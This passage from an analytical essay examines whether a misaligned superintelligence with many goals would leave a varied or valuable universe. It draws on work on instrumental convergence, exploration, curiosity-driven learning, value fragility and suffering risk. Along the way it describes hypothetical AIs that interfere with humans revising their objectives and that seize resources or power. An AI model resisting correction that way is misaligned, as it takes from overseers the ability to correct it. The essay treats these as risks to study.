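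The human does better than in the theorem if the robot has to keep the missing features unchanged, or if the human can regularly revise the objective as the world changes. Combining the two leads to the best possible outcome in the model. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that revision works only if the robot doesn't interfere with it, and an AI that guards its goals would interfere.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) use a simpler model to test the hope that an AI with no interest in the part of the universe where humans live would ignore it. They divide the universe into regions and define the AI's utility as the sum of its scores for each region. The AI is indifferent to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens. Even so, the region may contain what they call a "cheap lunch", a project that returns all the resources the AI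 puts into it plus some extra, as solar panels do. They prove that adding a cheap lunch to a plan that otherwise leaves the region alone never lowers the AI's total score, as long as the project uses only resources the plan had left idle. If the extra resources are useful anywhere else, the total score rises.

So indifference doesn't protect a region unless the AI has no use for more resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful AI would leave humans alone only if it cared about the state of the region they live in, and warn that even then the region might not be safe.

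Could designers solve the problem by writing a much longer list? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to calculate how long the list would have to be. They consider an AI that knows its environment thoroughly and chooses whatever leads to the outcome its objective ranks highest. To keep the result above a chosen safety level, the objective must contain at least

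D / p

bits of information about what its designers want. Here p is the chance that even a capable AI could bring about any one particular outcome, taking the most achievable outcome. D measures how far the safety level is above what the AI would achieve with an arbitrary objective. If the safety level is 0.5 on a scale where an arbitrary objective gets about 0.001, D is roughly 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designers need to supply at least four billion bits. A list of a hundred terms with their weights might contain a few thousand.

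The division by p is there because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes the AI will be able to reach, so they have to specify how good a huge number of them are. The theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is tells you nothing about any other, which is far too pessimistic about human values. Somebody who knows that it is bad to poison one city doesn't need separate instructions for other cities. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which similar outcomes can have the same value, and argue that the number would remain enormous. Its exact size depends on how well an AI can generalise from what people tell it, which the theorem doesn't establish. Still, the result makes it unlikely that going from one arbitrary term to a hundred would be nearly enough.

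They also prove that an AI with modest information about its designers' wishes can do more good than harm if it optimizes only weakly. In their model, catastrophe results from optimizing competently, while clumsy behaviour is mostly harmless.

### Goals that don't call for everything

All of this assumes that the AI's utility function scores the state of the world and that more resources let the AI score higher. Neither has to be true. A chess program plays far better than any human, but it never tries to win by hacking its opponent's computer or acquiring a more powerful one, because it considers only legal moves on the board.

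An agent can also score its own actions. Imagine a trading program that works out what a ruthless, profit-seeking trader would do in its place. It gets 1 point for copying that trade if it is legal, 1 point for doing nothing if it is illegal, and no points otherwise. The program maximizes a utility function and could make a lot of money, but it can't raise its score by getting richer, since it never gets more than 1 point for a decision.

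Maximizing utility doesn't by itself mean wanting the whole universe, as critics who use examples like these rightly say. But like the orthogonality thesis, this is a point about which agents are possible. Companies have good commercial reasons to build agents that stay within bounds, because an assistant that breaks the law to finish a task is a liability. They also have a reason to reward results because, as Marklund and colleagues note, people can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, whereas they would need to know how in order to reward the right actions.

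In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) sought a more general account of how many goals give an agent reason to seek power. He thought that earlier results, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, relied too much on particular assumptions, such as separate regions with fixed rules for producing resources. He instead models an agent whose utility function is chosen at random, without favouring any outcome over another, and asks what it would probably pursue. He concludes that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that this often predicts little about what an agent will do. Many choices give an agent more power to do some things and less power to do others, so nobody can say which it would prefer without knowing its goals. The prediction is better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, as a superintelligence might.

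An AI with many goals would be content with a small part of the universe only if every one of its goals could be satisfied with limited resources. A chess program that also wanted to make as many staples as possible would still want matter for the staples. But a single constraint, if it is strong enough, can limit how the AI pursues all its other goals. An AI with a thousand goals and an overriding objection to taking what belongs to others would leave their planets alone.

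In a weighted sum, however, a consideration overrides the others only if its weight is large enough. Suppose an AI loses a billion points if it destroys humanity. That would stop it from doing so for a million staples, worth 3 million points, but not for 10²⁰ staples. To deter it in every case, the penalty would have to grow with the points the AI could gain, or the total from its other goals would have to be capped below a billion points.

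## Why an efficient agent repeats what works

An AI whose goal is to make clocks first has to find out how best to make them. It will try many designs, and may look inventive for a while. Some people who hope for a varied universe build on this, arguing that nothing becomes superintelligent without exploring, and that a mind with a habit of exploring wouldn't make the same clock for ten billion years.

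### When searching stops paying

An agent explores when it tries an option to learn how good it is, and exploits when it uses the best option it has found so far. Each test uses time or matter that could have gone to the best known option, so the agent has to decide when to stop testing.

Suppose an AI has enough matter for a million clocks. Each clock earns between 0 and 1 point depending on its design, and an untried design is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Testing a design costs 50 points' worth of matter. If the best design so far earns b, a new one has a 1 − b chance of beating it, and on average a better design closes half the remaining gap. Another test is therefore worth about

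1,000,000 × (1 − b)² / 2

points.

| Best design so far | Chance that the next is better | Average gain from another test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 125,000 points |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5,000 points |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50 points |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.5 points |

At 0.99, the benefit of another test no longer outweighs the matter it would use, so the AI stops testing. Reaching that point takes about a hundred tests and half a per cent of the matter. The AI then builds roughly 995,000 clocks, all to the same design.

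With more matter, the AI would search for longer, but the universe would end up more uniform. If it had enough matter for 10¹⁸ clocks, it would run about a hundred million tests, which would use only one part in 200 million of that matter.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a hypothetical AI that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and can't calculate the best recipe in advance. Given a billion galaxies, it might use up one trying every plausible cheesecake once. It would then turn the rest into copies of the best cheesecake it had found. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care.

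### A taste for new things

Yudkowsky first made this argument in "In Praise of Boredom", a 2009 essay on the blog Overcoming Bias. He says that humans want a steady supply of new things for its own sake, though boredom may have evolved because it made our ancestors explore. An agent without this taste, such as a paperclip maximizer, searches only as much as that helps it reach its goal, and otherwise uses the most efficient method it knows.

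He also imagines aliens who don't mind repetition. All of them might spend their lives replaying the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, perhaps while unconscious machines looked for a better one.

Humans accept some repetition too, since nobody wants to get bored with breathing. Yudkowsky thinks novelty should count only at a middle level. Breathing, cell division and the laws of physics are below that level, because they can hardly vary and more interesting activities depend on them. Thinking is above it, because a person can think in the same general way for a lifetime and still have endlessly different thoughts. A physicist would be no better off if she got bored with changing her beliefs to fit the evidence and started believing whatever she read on an internet forum.

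At the middle level, something is novel, roughly, if it contains something to learn that earlier insights don't already cover, so changing the colour of a few pixels doesn't make a game new. Other minds might draw the line elsewhere. Aliens who found a game fresh whenever its colours changed slightly would seem to us to do the same thing for ever. If they got bored much faster than we do, they might see one day of one human life and have no interest in seeing any others.

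Robin Hanson, the economist who founded the blog, asked whether this was the human idea of boredom or just Yudkowsky's, since plenty of people happily succeed in the same way year after year. He thought that when they want a new car every year, they want it for status and don't expect to learn from it. Other readers replied that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, and that nobody watches the same film on every trip to the cinema. Hanson may well be right that Yudkowsky is unusually fond of learning. If so, some people would lose less in a repetitive future than Yudkowsky thinks, but an efficient AI would still have the same reasons to create one.

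### Is boredom useful to every agent?

Tim Tyler, a persistent critic in the comments, argued that boredom helps any agent reach its goals. An agent exploring unknown territory does better if, like a bored creature, it avoids sampling the same spot again and again. He thought the paperclip maximizer seemed immune to boredom only because, in Yudkowsky's story, it had run out of things to explore. Yudkowsky later agreed that any ideal decision-maker would share a certain kind of boredom, but said it would lead to a future we would find worthless. Tyler complained that Yudkowsky gave hardly any argument for that last claim.

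The AI in the clock example never tests a design twice, so it is very easily bored in Tyler's sense, yet it still builds 995,000 identical clocks. Tyler is right about how an efficient agent searches, but his argument leads to a varied universe only if the search uses up most of the agent's resources.

Another critic pointed out that coast guards and fruit flies both search in patterns called Lévy flights, which combine many short moves with an occasional long one, because these are mathematically efficient. He concluded that boredom approximates the best way to explore, and that a superintelligence would have a better version of it. But even if a pattern is the best way to search, it may not be best to keep searching forever. A coast guard crew, for example, goes home once it has found the missing boat.

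The same critic suggested that a paperclip maximizer would never run out of interesting mathematics, because some kinds of problem are undecidable, meaning that no single method solves every case. A reader answered that an AI has no reason to work on a problem just because it exists, and can often find a way around it. He thought games were better evidence. Beginners have few coherent strategies, intermediate players have many, and near-perfect players have few again. Speedrunners can finish *Elden Ring*, a video game meant to challenge experts for hours, in under seven minutes by running through a few doors and twitching on the spot. Working out such a route may be fascinating the first time, but not after that.

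Those games have fixed rules, though, and the critic had a fair point about rivals. If a paperclip maximizer shared the universe with other intelligent civilizations, it would have to keep thinking about what they might do. Its defences could keep changing for as long as the rivalry lasted, even if it kept making the same paperclips.

### Would the search ever end?

The clock example also assumes that there is a best possible design. Suppose instead that designs could get better without limit. One new design in four is at least twice as good as a basic one, one in a hundred is ten times as good, and one in a million is a thousand times as good. The best design found then improves with the square root of the number of tests. An AI that spends a share s of its matter on tests ends up with a total proportional to

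(1 − s) × √s

which is highest when s is a third. However much matter it had, this AI would spend a third of it on research. The other two thirds would still be copies of one thing.

There are good reasons to expect technological progress to reach a limit. In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, Magnus Vinding considers futures in which the main technologies have become as good as physics allows. He estimates that at current rates of progress, computing would reach that point within about 250 years. Physics may allow more improvement than we now think, but he expects that to run out eventually too. His date is a rough extrapolation, but even a large error wouldn't affect the argument, because a search that took a million years would still fill only 0.01 per cent of ten billion years.

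Vinding also expects advanced civilizations to end up with very similar technology, because the same physical limits would lead them to the same designs. If so, an AI's power stations and computers would be as uniform as its clocks.

Vinding thinks that algorithms and goals could still vary, and that a civilization might badly want information about others it could meet, since a rival with equally good technology would be the main remaining threat. It might even delay expanding into space to get this information. He offers this as speculation, but it is a plausible way for exploration to stay useful after engineering is finished.

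### Curiosity as one goal among many

An AI with many goals might also value discovery for its own sake, not only as a means to its other goals. Curiosity is a more plausible goal for an AI than most human traits are, because it helps an agent learn.

*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, a LessWrong post, replies that an AI needs only the behaviour that curiosity produces. An AI sent to fetch coffee can avoid trucks without fearing death, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if one hit it. It can also investigate surprises because doing so has proved useful. One reader objected that this describes a finished superintelligence and leaves out how training would produce one. The reader expected powerful AIs to have a curiosity drive by default, because it gives an agent something to learn from when other rewards are rare.

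The essayist Gwern thinks curiosity emerges only for some agents in some environments. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy a trained cat's brain into it, but a robot cat could start with a copy. Robots that pooled their experience might each need very little curiosity. This makes strong curiosity less certain, but still possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares think even an AI with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation of how much each piece of information would improve its decisions. That makes sense if the AI regards curiosity as a tool, but an AI that wants discoveries for their own sake should protect its curiosity as it would any other terminal goal. Yudkowsky and Soares do allow that language models may end up with some useful strategies mixed into their terminal goals.

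### Agents that watch television

Researchers have built AIs that want nothing except novelty. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly video games. Each agent tried to predict what would happen after its next action, and its reward was the size of its error,

r = ‖predicted − observed‖²

so it got the most reward where it understood least. This worked surprisingly well. One agent got through 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward for progress. Agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start, which they could already predict.

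The researchers then tested a known worry about this kind of reward, using a maze of nine rooms with a goal in the last one. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while an agent that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. But learning slowed drastically when they put a television in the maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. No agent can learn to predict a random channel, so switching channels keeps earning a reward. Some agents still learned to reach the goal if the experiment ran for long enough.

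*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) already described a similar trap, in which an agent stares at leaves moving in the wind. It mentioned an old proposal to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for getting them wrong, but said nobody knew a practical way to measure that improvement. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* describes a different solution, in which the agent predicts how a fixed, randomly wired network will respond to what it sees. The right answer for a given image never changes, so familiar places stop being rewarding.

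*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) instead has the agent estimate how much of its error is noise that learning cannot remove.

Rewarding improvement worked in a small recent test. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) used a grid in which half the squares showed a fixed pattern of 200 pixels and the other half showed new random pixels on every visit. After 35,000 steps, an agent rewarded for error had an average error of 7.11 on the fixed patterns, no better than guessing, which would have given about 7.07. An agent rewarded for improvement reduced its error to 2.94.

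A superintelligence's ability to recognise static wouldn't protect it from the trap. If its goal really were to be surprised, it would know that static was the source of surprise that took the fewest resources, and it would make as much static as it could.

### A maximally curious AI

In 2023 Elon Musk proposed that his company xAI make its AI safe by making it "maximally curious". He thought such an AI would be on humanity's side because a world with humans is more interesting than one without. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their curiosity usually harms the flies. An AI could scan us, run some crude simulations, and move on to something else.

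Alexander also doubted that developers could tell which kind of curiosity they had produced. An AI that explored Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune might really want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or it might measure interest by a formula that scores random noise above humans. The television in the maze is a small example of such a "superstimulus", which scores very high but which people would find dull. Alexander suspected that most formal definitions of curiosity have one.

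According to *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page on the book's website, an AI that did find humans interesting could almost certainly find a more interesting use for our atoms. These are strong objections to relying on curiosity for our survival, but weaker objections to hoping only for variety. An AI running every experiment it could think of would do many different things, at least until it had little left to learn.

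### Which kind of novelty would prevent tiling

Whether a taste for novelty would stop an AI from tiling the universe depends on what counts as new.

| What earns points | What the AI could make |
|---|---|
| Any physical difference | The same clock with a different serial number on each copy |
| Unpredictability | Static |
| Improvement in the AI's own knowledge | Computers and experiments, then whatever else it wants |
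| Something to learn from each object that no other object teaches | A different kind of thing every time |

Only the last definition rules out tiling. It is close to Yudkowsky's middle level, but it applies to what the AI makes, whereas curiosity applies to what the AI knows. A curious AI could learn all it wanted about clocks from one of each kind and then build a trillion copies of its favourite. An AI that fit the last definition would have to compare each new object with everything it had made anywhere. Its distant copies couldn't do this by asking one another, though it could give each of them a separate range of designs before they left. It would also have to keep devoting a substantial share of its resources to novelty as those resources grew, or nearly everything it made would be repeated objects that served its other goals.

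Training does reward learning, so it could plausibly produce the third kind of novelty-seeking. It's harder to see how it would produce the fourth. If users complained about stories that repeated earlier ones, developers might train the AI to avoid this. But each user would object only to stories they had already read, so the AI could satisfy them all by telling each one the same series of stories.

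## Whether more goals make it likelier that something humans value survives

The hopeful argument is that each extra goal is another chance for a misaligned superintelligence to want something worth having, and so to leave something good behind. Even if it isn't curious, an AI with a hundred goals might want music, friendship, happy animals or something nobody has thought of yet.

### A hundred lottery tickets

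Suppose that each of an AI's goals has a chance q of being worthwhile, and that the goals are independent, so that learning about one tells us nothing about the others. The chance that at least one of n goals is worthwhile is then

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Chance for each goal | 1 goal | 10 goals | 100 goals | 1,000 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
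| One in 100 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Suppose an AI has a hundred independent goals, each with probability q of being worthwhile. If q is one in a million, the chance that at least one goal is worthwhile is about one in ten thousand, and if q is one in a hundred, it is 63 per cent. Two people who agree on the number of goals can therefore reach very different estimates because they disagree about q. Yudkowsky overstates his case when he claims that the number of goals makes no difference, since a hundred goals are about a hundred times as likely as one to include a worthwhile goal when q is small. But if q is one in a million, the odds are still very poor.

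The goals may not be independent, either. Suppose that one training run in a hundred gives an AI only decent goals, and the other ninety-nine give it no decent goals. Each goal then has a 1 per cent chance of being decent, but the chance that the AI has at least one decent goal is also 1 per cent, however many goals it has.

Being unsure about q has a similar effect. If q is equally likely to be one in a hundred or one in a million, an average of about half a per cent, then a thousand independent goals have about a 50 per cent chance of including a good one, because a thousand goals hardly help if q is one in a million. Treating q as if it were equal to its average would wrongly put the chance at 99.3 per cent.

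### Monkeys that know some English

Yudkowsky thinks q is practically zero, which is why he compares an AI's hundred goals to monkeys typing Shakespeare. He also anticipates the objection that modern AIs learn from human writing. He answers that monkeys who chose each letter according to how often it follows the previous two in English would be vastly more likely than ordinary monkeys to produce Shakespeare, but still wouldn't produce it.

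The sonnet line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" has 37 letters and spaces. A monkey typing at random on a keyboard with 27 keys has about a one in 10⁵³ chance of producing it. If knowing English narrows the choice at each keystroke to nine keys, the chance rises by a factor of about 450 million billion, but is still only about one in 10³⁵.

However, a modern language model can write out the whole sonnet, because it learned from text that contains it. Goals learned from human data aren't random draws either, and we can't learn from the comparison with monkeys how far from random they are. Yudkowsky's best reply, from his book, is that an AI can learn all about kindness from human writing without coming to care about it. q could be well above one in a hundred if an AI's goals come mostly from imitating people, or as low as he thinks if they come mostly from whatever happened to earn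 reward.

The answer also depends on what counts as success. Yudkowsky asks for galaxies full of sentient beings who have fun and care about each other. In the discussion under *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?*, one reader's instinctive reaction to warp drives and Dyson spheres (vast structures that collect a star's energy) was "cool", and the reader thought that some human would find a large range of things cool. Another said that being somewhat interesting was a very low bar, and that people should distinguish it from keeping much of what humanity values. An AI with many goals might easily meet that low bar. Udell agreed that a universe of rival AIs expanding at nearly the speed of light would be slightly cool, but suspected that efficient behaviour on that scale might be boring.

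### One missing piece

*Value is Fragile* (2009) gives Yudkowsky's main reason for setting the bar high. He thinks the future could contain a strange but worthwhile civilization that a cosmopolitan would welcome, but only if the goals that shape the future inherit a great deal, reliably and in detail, from human morals and from our ideas about how morals should improve. Otherwise, he says, the future will contain almost nothing of worth.

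He supports this with three imaginary minds, each with nearly all of human values but one piece missing. One never gets bored, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it forever.

Another wants the feelings that humans most enjoy, but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, met the perfect lover or helped a friend when it has done none of these things.

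The last mind values everything humans do except subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he isn't sure such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

All three bundles include a huge number of human goals, far more than the hopeful argument requires, but he considers all three futures worthless. He writes, "A single blow and all value shatters", though he adds that only some blows would do it. He also doesn't expect the missing value to return, since nobody would be left who wanted it back.

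Someone could reject his verdict on particular cases, as a hedonist, who would be delighted with the first future, would. But the cases reveal a gap in the hopeful argument, which relies on the number of worthwhile goals that survive and on the assumption that each is worth something without the others.

### Goods that need each other

Suppose an AI has inherited two human-like goals, pleasure and discoveries, with returns that diminish enough for it to want plenty of both. A minimal circuit that feels one unit of pleasure takes 1 unit of matter. An unfeeling machine that makes one discovery takes 10 units. A scientist who makes the discovery and gets a unit of pleasure from it takes 12. The AI can get the same pleasure and discovery with 11 units by building the circuit and the machine separately, so it never builds a scientist. It fills one region of space with circuits, whose pleasure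 isn't about anything, and another with machines, so nobody enjoys the discoveries.

Both goals have survived in this universe. If goods simply add up, the universe contains a great deal of value. But if a discovery is worth much more when somebody enjoys it, and pleasure is worth much more when it is about something real, most of the value is lost. The AI would build scientists if they took less than 11 units of matter, but only to save matter. To build them reliably, it would need a third goal of having discovery and pleasure occur together.

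In an essay in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse go further and treat the value of the future as a product of many factors. These might include happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 averages 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. If there are five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth 0.03. Even a future better than 999 in every 1,000 is worth only about 0.48.

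If this is right, an AI's goals must include several particular things at once. Suppose a worthwhile future requires five goals, and an AI has a one in ten chance of acquiring each. If the chances are independent, its chance of acquiring all five is one in 100,000. If the five always come together, it is one in ten. Correlation between goals therefore raises the odds of a good outcome when several goals are necessary, though it lowers them when one would be enough. Goals learned from the same human writing might well come together, which makes human data a better reason for hope than the number of goals.

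MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the product to a human life. Someone with good health, friends and money but severe depression may have a life closer to the average than to the best. That's plausible, but most people in that position still have lives worth living, whereas a product with one factor near zero is near zero. The comparison is therefore better evidence that goods strengthen each other than that losing one destroys the value of the rest.

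The list of necessary goods may also be short. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of things whose loss would destroy most of the future's expected value. But he says that if an alien species had independently evolved just the few things on the list, we might even want to be friends with them. In a discussion of *Value is Fragile*, he gave rough odds in words, not figures. He thought evolved aliens would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, and had a medium chance of getting bored the way humans do. For an AI that careless programmers had built or that had improved itself, he rated pleasure and pain as medium and boredom as low. "Medium" is surprisingly high for a machine that is supposed to leave nothing of worth.

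### Faces without noses

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that value is fragile in any sense that matters for modern AI. She points out that Yudkowsky's examples all remove one component of human value entirely, such as boredom. By the same argument, human faces are fragile, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. But an AI that has learned to draw faces from photographs almost never leaves out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. Grace suspects that people in 2009 expected to write values down, and that they haven't updated their conclusion now that machines learn from data.

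She also finds it hard to imagine a small error that would be a disaster. An AI might have a slightly different concept of justice, or value satisfaction a little more relative to joy, and she can't see why either difference would ruin the universe.

Soares wasn't impressed by the faces and said he would pay attention when the image that an AI rates as most face-like looks human. A face generator normally produces typical faces, whereas a superintelligence would look for the future that scored highest by its own standards, which could be very different from a typical good one. When researchers search for the image that makes part of a network respond most strongly, they often get noise and meaningless patterns instead of a perfect cat or face. One of Grace's defenders replied that face generators don't have this problem, however hard anyone pushes them. But Soares's objection was about a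 system that judges images, and a generator that reliably draws ordinary faces doesn't show that the image such a system scores highest would be an ordinary face.

Another difficulty, which Wentworth raised in an earlier debate about Grace's views, is that "slightly different" has no fixed meaning. Two sets of values that seem close to a human might be far apart in the concepts an AI uses, and vice versa. An AI's errors might therefore not be small in human terms, as the ones Grace describes are. Others in that debate answered that machines have become good at learning what humans consider similar, at least for pictures and speech. Wentworth replied that nobody could verify this for values.

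Grace's most persuasive argument is that human values cover a range. People differ from one another, probably even after thinking hard about what they want, and one person might end up with different values depending on how their reflection happened to go. An AI whose goals fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than some other human deciding the future. Grace acknowledges that a deceptive AI could want almost anything.

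She is optimistic about AIs that developers train to have human-like goals, and her optimism depends on how close the whole set of goals is to ours. It gives little reason for hope about an AI with a thousand strange drives left over from training on coding tasks.

### Are other people paperclip maximizers?

The best general argument for fragility is called extremal Goodhart, which Carlsmith sets out in his essay "An even deeper atheism". The true measure of value and a slightly wrong version of it agree fairly well on familiar cases. But a superintelligence that maximizes the wrong version searches a far larger range of possibilities, where the two may no longer agree at all. If they don't, the highest possible score on the wrong measure is no evidence of a future's true value, and you should expect that future to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter.

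Carlsmith illustrates this with Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to the trains around San Francisco. All the lines follow the same route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line goes in the opposite direction, to Warm Springs. Moral systems likewise lead to similar conclusions about theft and charity, but following each one with unlimited power would produce very different universes.

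Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, because nobody has explained in detail when and why the agreement breaks down. He also notes that it applies to humans as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content to repeat the best experience forever, or to live in an experience machine. If Yudkowsky's examples are right, these people are roughly paperclip maximizers from his point of view. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness, while negative utilitarians want to minimize suffering and might prefer a universe with nobody in it. Even two classical utilitarians could have slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, and each would consider the other's ideal universe a waste.

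If you carried the argument far enough, you would distrust the person you will be next year, after reading a book or falling in love had changed your values a little. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion. Carlsmith thinks that plenty of humans, given the power of a superintelligence, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

If he is right, the fragility of human values has limits, and some AIs' values might fall within them too. Yudkowsky could reply that humans share bodies, genes and brains that AIs lack. That probably makes human values more alike, but nobody has shown how alike values need to be for something we value to survive. These limits would help only if an AI's goals, taken together, came close to human values, and Udell's argument that training favours simpler goals is a reason to doubt that they would.

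### Values that might come back

Human values might also survive without anybody passing them on, if the conditions that produced them recur. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and early contributor to these debates, sorted human values by the kind of creature likely to have them:

| Who would probably have them | Values |
|---|---|
| All intelligent agents | Power, resources |
| Minds of roughly human ability | Boredom, knowledge |
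| Anything that has to compete and evolve | Reproduction, survival, family |
| Evolving creatures that can't copy their minds | Individual identity, fear of death |
| Evolving creatures that can't trigger their own rewards | Pleasure, pain |
| Creatures that reproduce sexually | Beauty, status, sex |
| Intelligent creatures that reproduce sexually | Music, art, literature, humour |
| Intelligent creatures that can't directly prove what they believe | Honesty, reputation, piety |

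He put these above values that depend on a particular environment, such as a taste for sugar, or on chance, such as a love of Mozart.

Dai thought that only power and resources would survive without special effort if one AI took over quickly, but that many of the other values on his list could survive in other futures. This gives some support to people who hope for a society of competing AIs, though the AIs themselves might lack some of those values. They could copy their minds, so they would have less need to fear death. They might also be able to prove their intentions by opening their code to inspection, which would reduce their need for honesty. And they wouldn't reproduce sexually, which is where music and humour come from in Dai's scheme.

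Another reader replied that it doesn't matter how many values survive if one essential value is missing. That is correct if *Value is Fragile* is right, but the reader conceded that nobody had established which values are essential.

A reader of Udell's post argued, hopefully, that natural selection had no foresight, yet many people want children for their own sake, which is fairly close to what it was selecting for. A designer with even a little foresight might get much closer. This supports the idea that someone aiming for a particular goal can come close to it, but it gives no reason to expect accidental goals to land close to what humans value.

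### How much a small share is worth

Even if the hopeful argument succeeds and one of an AI's goals is worthwhile, that goal might get only a tiny part of the AI's resources, as the arithmetic of diminishing returns showed. Whether that would be very valuable or barely matter depends on how value grows with resources.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If the AI used a millionth of its resources as well as anyone could, and value is proportional to resources, it would achieve a millionth of the value that was possible. That would still be 20,000 galaxies of wonderful lives, vastly more good than has ever happened on Earth. So people could be right both to hope for a more valuable universe and to mourn the lost potential.

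The AI probably wouldn't use its share that well. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the best uses of resources are far better than nearly all others, as the best experiences seem to be. In one survey they cite, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If the AI's idea of a happy life were a thousandth as good as the best possible life using the same amount of matter, its millionth share would achieve only a billionth of what was possible.

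The result is very different if value has an upper limit that is easy to get close to. Many people would feel that a hundred billion free and happy people living around one star would be most of what they could hope for. There are about 10²² stars within reach, so on this view an AI could bring about a mostly great future by devoting one part in 10²² of its resources to such a place.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think few plausible moral views are so easily satisfied. Capping the value of the whole universe wouldn't make a view easily satisfied, because the universe may already contain countless other civilizations. Anything that happens here would then be a small change to a huge total, and the value of small changes is roughly proportional to their size. The view would have to cap the value of the difference our own civilization makes, and they find that harder to defend.

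They conclude that a great future is a narrow target, even if humans stay in control. MacAskill guesses that a future under human control would be less than 10 per cent as good as the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. An AI that acquired its goals by accident seems even less likely to bring about a great future. But his guess also makes the comparison less one-sided, because an AI that achieved 1 per cent of what was possible would do at least a tenth as well as he expects humans to do.

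### Goals that produce suffering

Having more goals also makes an AI more likely to have a terrible one. If each goal independently had a 1 per cent chance of being worthwhile, a 1 per cent chance of causing suffering on a large scale, and a 98 per cent chance of being pointless, adding goals would raise the chance of having a worthwhile one and the chance of having a harmful one equally.

| Goals | At least one worthwhile | At least one harmful | A worthwhile one and no harmful one |
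|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% | 23% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.004% |

The chance that an AI has at least one good goal and no harmful ones peaks at about 69 goals and then falls. An AI with a thousand goals would almost certainly produce both very good and very bad outcomes.

Goals closer to human ones are more likely to involve minds, which, unlike paperclips, can suffer. Yudkowsky's "medium" rating covered pain as well as pleasure. One of his readers brought up the Kzinti, warlike aliens from science fiction, whose ideal world contains exploration and technology but also duels to the death. An AI that had learned from human stories to value courage might want heroes to face real danger, which would require victims.

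The view that made a small share of good so valuable depends heavily on how bad things are counted. Suppose there is a ceiling on how much good things can add to the value of the future, but no limit on how much bad things can subtract. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a single star system's worth of suffering could then prevent a civilization spread across all 10²² stars from being mostly great. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this problem, but has the odd result that when vast amounts of good and bad cancel out, adding one pleasant solar system can turn a worthless future into a nearly ideal one.

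The table also rests on the assumption that harmful goals are as common as worthwhile ones, but harmful goals may be rarer. MacAskill expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones, though he is writing about futures run by humans. However, he also estimates that suffering should count about four to ten times as much as happiness. With that weighting, an AI that devoted equal resources to happiness and suffering of equal intensity would leave a universe worse than one full of staples.

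## What complexity is, and how much of it an AI-run universe would contain

Some people who don't expect a misaligned superintelligence to share any human values still hope that it would leave a complicated universe instead of a dull one. An AI with many goals might seem likely to do so. But "complicated" has several precise definitions, and a universe can score very high on one and close to zero on another. People who argue about this also tend to focus on different things, some on what the AI would make and others on the machinery it would need to make it.

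### Four measures

Suppose somebody records three universes, each as a string of a trillion bits (zeros and ones) at some chosen level of detail. The first consists of identical paperclips in neat stacks, the second of random noise, and the third of living worlds like ours.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. The paperclip universe has a short program, which contains the design of one clip and an instruction to repeat it. Noise has no pattern, so its shortest program has to contain the whole string and is about a trillion bits long. The living worlds fall in between, because they are full of both patterns and accidents.

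Entropy measures how much uncertainty there is about which arrangement a process will produce. If arrangement i has probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A trillion tosses of a fair coin have a trillion bits of entropy, and a machine that always stacks the same clips in the same way has none. (Physicists also count the hidden motions of atoms, so real paperclips would have plenty of entropy as heat, but it wouldn't show in the stacks.)

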